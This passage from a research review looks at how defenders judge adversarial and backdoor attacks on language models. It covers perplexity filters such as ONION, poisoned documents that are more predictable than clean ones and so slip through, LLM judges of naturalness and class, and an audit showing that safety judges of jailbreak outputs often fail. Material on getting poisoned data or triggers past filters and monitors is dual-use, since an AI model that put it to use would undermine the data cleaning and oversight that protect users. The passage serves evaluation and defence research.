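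*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) set ONION's threshold to 0 for unknown datasets to avoid tuning it. But a threshold of 0 flags any word whose deletion makes the text even slightly more predictable, and most ordinary sentences probably contain such a word.

A change of source can cause errors in detecting watermarks, the hidden statistical patterns that identify a model's output. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found that a threshold set on one model's unwatermarked text wrongly flagged about 0.9% of that model's text but 4.7% of human text. Setting a threshold on each of four sources and using the highest kept false positives near 1% but detected somewhat less watermarked text. A perplexity filter could use the same method, but if one source had nine times the perplexity of another, as the tweets and exam questions did, the highest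 threshold would let through almost anything written in the style of the more predictable source.

### Planted documents that were easier to predict

In a test on financial text, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for clean ones. The AUC for detecting planted documents by high perplexity was 0.197, which means that a randomly chosen planted document had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one only about 20% of the time. A filter that flags high perplexity would therefore usually do worse than random flagging.

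The score still contained information, since a filter that flagged low perplexity would have had an AUC of 0.803. But it is hard to know which direction to use. On the two other datasets in the same test, flagging high perplexity gave AUCs of 0.548 and 0.760, so reversing the filter would have made it worse on both. A filter could flag both extremes, but it would also flag clean documents with very predictable wording.

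These results also show that average perplexity is a poor guide to filtering. Planted and clean documents had almost the same average, 13.1 and 13.3, on the dataset with an AUC of 0.760. On the dataset where the AUC was close to chance, the average was 12.2 for planted documents and 29.0 for clean ones. A few extreme scores probably raised the clean average there, as with You and Lowd's blog posts, without making the other documents easier to separate.

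Machine-written text often has low perplexity. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for machine-text detectors, found that human writing was significantly less predictable to Llama 2. The poisoned texts in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also had lower median perplexity than the clean ones on all three datasets, and a filter that flags high perplexity had AUCs of 0.414, 0.098 and 0.084. The assumption that poisoned text is hard to predict held for the 2020 attacks that inserted words, but it fails for fluent text.

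The financial result shows that text can be predictable without being typical. The planted documents varied much less in perplexity than clean financial documents, with a standard deviation of 1.9 compared with 13.9. A document without the names, figures and specialist terms of real ones could be easier to predict and still seem vague to a reader in the field, but the perplexity figures can't show whether anyone would notice.

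### A trigger that people noticed

The user study in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* found the opposite mismatch. When people had to pick one text out of five, they found one kind of triggered text 97% of the time, but ONION had flagged only 3.4% of such texts.

The trigger was a sentence that didn't fit the subject or style of the text around it. Almost every reader would notice such a sentence at once. But ONION measures how deleting a single word changes perplexity, so it can miss a sentence that is out of place as a whole but contains no unusual words.

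The human result is strong, at 33 of 34 people (95% confidence interval about 85% to 99%). But it is narrow, because each participant made only one choice for this kind of trigger and was more alert than an ordinary reader.

ONION's result depends on its threshold. It flagged none of the clean texts, so the setting was very strict, and a lower threshold might have caught more triggers but also produced some false positives. The study doesn't report an AUC for ONION, which would have shown whether any threshold could have worked well.

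People weren't always better than the filter. When the trigger was a topic instead of a sentence, participants did worse than chance and ONION flagged nothing. A text about an ordinary topic contains little that a reader or a language model would pick out as unusual.

### What passing the filter is worth

Perplexity filters are good at catching crude alterations with little computation. ONION removes most rare inserted words without human labour, and it needs only 21 perplexity calculations for a 20-word review. Scrambled text is even easier to catch, and almost any sensible threshold would separate Chan and colleagues' shuffled restaurant reviews from the originals.

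*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested filters that developers use to clean training data. When the filters were applied one after another, the pass rate for reviews with a rare-word trigger was 3.4 percentage points lower than for clean reviews. The whole difference came from a perplexity filter. Published data-cleaning pipelines leave this filter out, and they showed no difference between the two kinds of review. Because the gap is small, adding the filter would have stopped only a little of this poison.

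How much a pass tells a defender depends on how often the filter misses altered text:

odds of alteration after a pass = odds before × (share of altered texts that pass) / (share of clean texts that pass)

For the rare-word trigger in film reviews, about 22% of poisoned texts and 71% of clean texts passed ONION unchanged, so a pass cuts the odds that a text is poisoned to about a third of what they were. For the out-of-place sentence in the 2025 study, 96.6% of triggered texts and all clean texts passed, so a pass hardly changes the odds. Because defenders rarely know which kind of trigger to expect, a pass is weak evidence that a text is unaltered. It is also weak evidence that a text reads naturally, since nearly every participant in the 2025 study noticed a trigger that ONION usually missed.

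## Language models as judges of class and naturalness

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and the evaluator has to infer from it what a reader would think. An evaluator who uses a large language model as a judge can ask directly, by giving the model the text and a question, such as whether a review is positive or negative. The model then writes a label or a score. The usual reason for using such judges instead of people, given in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), is that they are faster and cheaper.

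A single language model can also judge both class and naturalness without special training, whereas Chan and colleagues had to train a separate classifier to check the class. But the model's answers depend on how the question is worded, so two studies that each report a naturalness score from GPT-4o may have measured different things.

### Two rubrics for naturalness

*SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) flipped a few bits in language models' memory to make the models give wrong answers in readable prose. GPT-4o then rated the naturalness of the answers from 0 to 100. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) altered documents to make them rank higher in search results, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, rated their fluency from 1 to 5. Both papers print the instructions they gave the judge. The table matches the two scales as closely as the wording allows.

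| Kind of text | *SilentStriker* (0–100) | *SentAttack* (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent and natural | 90–100 | 5 |
| Understandable but awkward | 60–80 | 3 |
| Errors that hinder understanding | 60–80 | 2 |
| Almost incomprehensible, with some recognisable words | 60–80 | 1 |
| Random characters | 0–20 | 1 |

*SilentStriker* instructs its judge to give scores that are "as generous as possible", and its example "Superposition compute bit quantum use" gets a 60. On the five-point scale, 60 converts linearly to 3.4, which is better than "understandable but somewhat awkward". Under the *SentAttack* rubric, the same words would probably get a 1 or a 2, equivalent to 0 or 25 out of 100, so the instructions alone would make a difference of at least 35 points.

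The conclusions one can draw from a score depend on its scale. In one test, answers to maths problems averaged 66.0 before the damage and 63.0 after it. The drop is small, but both scores are close to the 60 for jumbled words. (Very short answers may have lowered both averages, since the rubric lists single words and numbers under the band from 30 to 50.) The documents that Wei and colleagues altered averaged 3.77, which converts to 69. That is close to 66.0, but on a much stricter scale.

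The *SentAttack* prompt also tells the judge to disregard whether the text is an adversarial attack, which could have the opposite effect by suggesting that it might be one. Human raters became more suspicious when Tonni and colleagues told them that most texts were altered, and a model judge might be affected in the same way. Scoring the original texts with the same prompt and model would remove much of this problem, because the evaluator could then report the change in score between the original and adversarial texts instead of the adversarial score alone.

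### GPT-4o's labels for word-level attacks

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to compare their new attack, also called LBA, with four earlier ones. All five replace words with synonyms and use only the classifier's label. The team collected texts that had fooled a BERT classifier within a small limit on attempts, which ranged from 50 for short film reviews to 400 for IMDb reviews. GPT-4o labelled each text, and the team recorded how often its label matched the original and how often it reported that it fully understood the text. The paper doesn't include the prompt.

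The table also includes labels from human volunteers and perplexity under GPT-2. The short film reviews average 20 words and the IMDb reviews 215.

| Texts and attack | Class kept, GPT-4o (%) | Class kept, people (%) | Fully understood, GPT-4o (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews: HLA | 60.6 | 62.8 | 28.4 | 428 |
| Short reviews: HQA-Attack | 62.4 | 65.2 | 32.8 | 344 |
| Short reviews: LeapAttack | 65.5 | 67.5 | 33.4 | 325 |
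| Short reviews: TextHoaxer | 66.1 | 66.0 | 34.5 | 304 |
| Short reviews: LBA | 66.2 | 70.4 | 38.0 | 209 |
| IMDb: HLA | 61.0 | 64.4 | 32.2 | 268 |
| IMDb: LeapAttack | 88.9 | 86.9 | 32.2 | 231 |
| IMDb: TextHoaxer | 88.8 | 88.6 | 46.9 | 176 |
| IMDb: HQA-Attack | 89.3 | 88.3 | 49.8 | 212 |
| IMDb: LBA | 91.9 | 90.6 | 68.0 | 90 |

GPT-4o gave the recorded label to 91.5% of the unaltered short reviews, so the attacks lowered its agreement by 25 to 31 points. If GPT-4o made no more mistakes on the altered short reviews than on the originals, the rough correction used earlier for Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey suggests that the attacks reversed the sentiment of 30% to 37% of them. For IMDb, where GPT-4o's baseline was 93.3%, the same calculation gives 2% to 5% for every attack except HLA, probably because these reviews are much longer.

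LBA had the highest rate of texts keeping their original label on all four datasets. On short reviews, however, it led TextHoaxer by only 0.1 points, and about a third of its texts no longer received their original label. Guo and colleagues conclude that LBA preserves meaning best, but the rate only measures whether a text keeps its class.

The "fully understood" rates are harder to interpret because the study doesn't report them for the original texts. For altered news items, GPT-4o's rate was only 10% to 16%. The attacks may have garbled the news badly, or short news items may often have been unclear to GPT-4o even without changes. A text can also be understandable without being natural. In one published example, LBA changed the "top notch" service of a Mexican restaurant to "top buttocks". A reader can easily guess what the reviewer meant but would still suspect that the text had been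 altered.

### Where the judge and perplexity differ

For the short film reviews, perplexity and GPT-4o's "fully understood" rate rank the five attacks in the same order. On the other datasets, the two measures rank some attacks differently. GPT-4o fully understood more of HQA-Attack's texts than LeapAttack's on both news and Yelp reviews, although HQA-Attack's had slightly higher perplexity. The gaps in GPT-4o's rates are only 0.6 and 2 points and may be due to chance.

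The difference on IMDb is larger. LeapAttack's perplexity was only 9% higher than HQA-Attack's, but GPT-4o fully understood 32.2% of its texts and 49.8% of HQA-Attack's. (LeapAttack and HLA have exactly the same rate, to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

Perplexity and the judge's answers disagree more across datasets. LBA's altered Yelp reviews had half the perplexity of its altered short film reviews, 105 against 209, but GPT-4o fully understood fewer of them, 32% against 38%. Length may be part of the reason. Based on average lengths and rates of change, LBA altered about 12 words in a Yelp review and 3 in a short film review. A few strange words have little effect on perplexity in a long text because it is averaged over all the words, but a single one may be enough for a judge to answer that it didn't fully understand the text. Length can't be the whole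 explanation, because LBA changed about nine words per IMDb review and GPT-4o fully understood 68% of those reviews.

In this study, the GPT-4o judge's ratings are a more independent test than GPT-2 perplexity, because LBA chooses among its candidate texts partly by their GPT-2 perplexity, and GPT-4o had no part in that search.

### What the volunteers' labels add

Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts from each attack on each of the two film datasets. Their results were all within about four points of GPT-4o's. In both sets of labels, HLA failed to preserve the class of far more IMDb reviews than the other attacks did. This agreement would be unlikely if GPT-4o's labels were mostly noise.

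However, the volunteers and GPT-4o did not label the same texts. The volunteers saw texts from attacks that were allowed more attempts and had used them to restore more of the original wording. HQA-Attack, for example, changed 25% of the words in the short reviews that GPT-4o labelled and 16% in the versions that the volunteers labelled. The gap between GPT-4o and the volunteers might have been different if they had labelled the same texts.

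A language-model judge and human raters could also have matching totals but disagree on many individual texts. If each gives the original label to 66% of texts, they may agree on all of the texts or on as few as 32%. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 55%. With only 50 texts per attack, the volunteers' figures have a margin of error of up to 13 points, so their labels don't establish that LBA is better than its closest rivals.

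### Judges and people on the same reviews

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compared language-model judges with people text by text. Klein was studying how to read concepts from a language model's internal activity and needed pairs of reviews that differed in only one respect. Two judges selected the pairs, so Klein tested the judges against existing human labels for restaurant reviews. Crowd workers had edited each review to change the opinion of either the food or the service, and five other workers had labelled both opinions before and after the edit.

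For 529 pairs, the judges decided whether each opinion was the same in both versions. gpt-oss-120b matched the majority of the workers in 92% of pairs. A single worker matched the majority of the other four about as often, in 90% to 91%. The smaller judge, Qwen3-32B, matched the workers' majority in only 77% to 84%, mostly because it reported changes that the workers had not. The same instructions can therefore work well with one judge and less well with another.

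Klein accepted an edit only if both judges found that the intended opinion had changed and the other had not, with no other major change of meaning and no loss of fluency. This rule rejected 84% of the edits that had failed according to the workers, but also half of those that had succeeded. (Some of the second group may have had faults that the workers' labels didn't cover.) If g is the share of good edits before filtering, the share after filtering is:

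g × 0.50 / (g × 0.50 + (1 − g) × 0.16)

In this sample g was 0.83, which gives the 94% that Klein reports. If only 66% of the edits had been good, the same rule would have produced a set with 86% good edits. Like AdvGLUE's four-vote rule, this kind of filter is better for building a dataset than for estimating how many texts were good before filtering.

Most of the failed edits in this test had changed the text too little, whereas an attack that loses the class has changed it too much. Klein's planted errors are closer to an attack of that kind. A model reversed the opinion in some accepted edits of Amazon reviews, and both judges accepted only 6% to 8% of the reversed reviews. They accepted 10% of reviews with scrambled words, partly because they had already rated some of the source reviews as not fluent.

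The judges were much less reliable on fluency than on opinions. They labeled so many untouched informal reviews non-fluent that Klein counted only cases where a fluent original became non-fluent. Even by that measure, Qwen3-32B flagged a loss of fluency in 51% of restaurant reviews with neutral words replaced by synonyms, and gpt-oss-120b in 8%. For the same reviews, the judges rated the service opinion unchanged in 91% and 100% of cases. There are no human fluency ratings to show which judge was more accurate, but a study of synonym attacks could reach opposite conclusions about naturalness depending on which judge it used.

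Asking the same judge again doesn't solve this, because a model can repeat its scores and still disagree with human raters. Tiwari had two small models score 300 answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34, while the raters correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. The scores were for general quality rather than class or naturalness, and larger models may do better.

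### Texts that divide people

Some disagreements between a language-model judge and human raters are not due to errors by the model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 14 text classification tasks from published political science studies, such as deciding whether a passage concerns gun control. They labelled 100 texts per task themselves and gave 13 language models the same instructions.

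To show where models and people disagree, each model was compared with one of the three human coders at a time, and the texts were sorted by whether the other two coders agreed. In the seven tasks with better human agreement, the models matched the remaining coder on about 89% of the texts the other two agreed on and 66% of the texts they disagreed on. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed with each other more on texts that the coders disagreed on.

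Clearer instructions helped both the human coders and the models. After the team rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Several recent models' agreement with the coders was between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the smaller models did worse under the longer instructions, so a rubric that works better for people may be too complicated for a weaker model.

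These were ordinary political texts, but word swaps can easily create the same doubt. If readers disagree about whether "gargantuan character interaction" is praise, a judge's label isn't simply right or wrong. Some of the short film reviews that GPT-4o gave a new label may have been ambiguous in this way. An "unclear" option would separate them from reviews whose sentiment had reversed, and having several people rate each text would show whether the judge errs mainly on texts that people find easy.

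Nakamura and colleagues also suggest using disagreement among models to choose which texts people should review. This saves labour if models tend to disagree on hard texts, but under attack they may all give the same wrong answer.

### An audit of safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this in a different field, when it tested judges of harmfulness, which researchers use to decide whether an attack has made a language model produce dangerous content. Its results do not directly address naturalness or sentiment, but its texts, like adversarial reviews, came from programs searching for a model's mistakes.

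The study compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 outputs from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Moving the threshold didn't help much. One judge, JailJudge, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's outputs, depending on the attack.

The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. One of them was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. If their errors had been independent, the second figure would also have been about 54%. The judges were nearly unanimous on some kinds of request and still usually wrong, so a vote among them would not have helped.

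These results look worse than they would in ordinary use because people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that almost any judge would get right. People found only 22% of the flagged outputs harmful. Suppose the first judge flags 100 of 1,000 outputs, and a second judge is right about half of those and all of the rest. The second judge's accuracy is 50% on the flagged outputs and 95% overall. The audit is therefore strong evidence about the doubtful cases, which determine whether an attack counts as successful, and weaker evidence about judges in general.

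### Attacks that fool the judge too

An altered review that fools a classifier may fool a language model for the same reason, for example because both associate a certain word with complaints. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues attacked a model that they call GPT-4o, though its full name identifies it as a mini version. With the small allowance, the attacks changed its answer for 72% of short film reviews and 51% of Yelp reviews. Those attacks targeted the mini model, while the texts that GPT-4o judged had targeted BERT. An attack on one model often fails on another, as AdvGLUE's transfer filter showed, but some of the texts that fooled BERT probably fooled GPT-4o too.

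This could distort the results for class preservation without being detected. If readers would give the original label to 80 of 100 altered reviews, and the judge mislabels 14 of those 80, the measured count is 66. An error-free judge would produce the same count for a set in which only 66 reviews had kept their class. The volunteers' similar figures suggest that the losses on short film reviews did not come mainly from the alterations fooling the judge, but without the volunteers' labels for unaltered reviews, one can't tell how careful they were.

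In this example the judge's mistakes make the attack look worse, because they count as lost labels. In the safety audit they made attacks look better, because an output that a judge wrongly called harmful counted as a success. Errors in an attack's favor help most when the attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of unnatural texts and a program submits 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An evaluator should therefore not use the same judge to select texts during the search and to rate the results.

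To measure the effect of a fooled judge, people have to label some of the texts that the judge has labelled, including those where its label matches the original. Let J be the share that the judge says kept their class, a the share of those that people confirm, and b the share of the remaining texts that people say kept their class after all. Then:

corrected share = J × a + (1 − J) × b

With J at 0.66, a at 0.95 and b at 0.25, the corrected share is 71%. Checking only the texts the judge rejected would give 74.5%, because it would miss the texts the judge accepted even though their class had changed.
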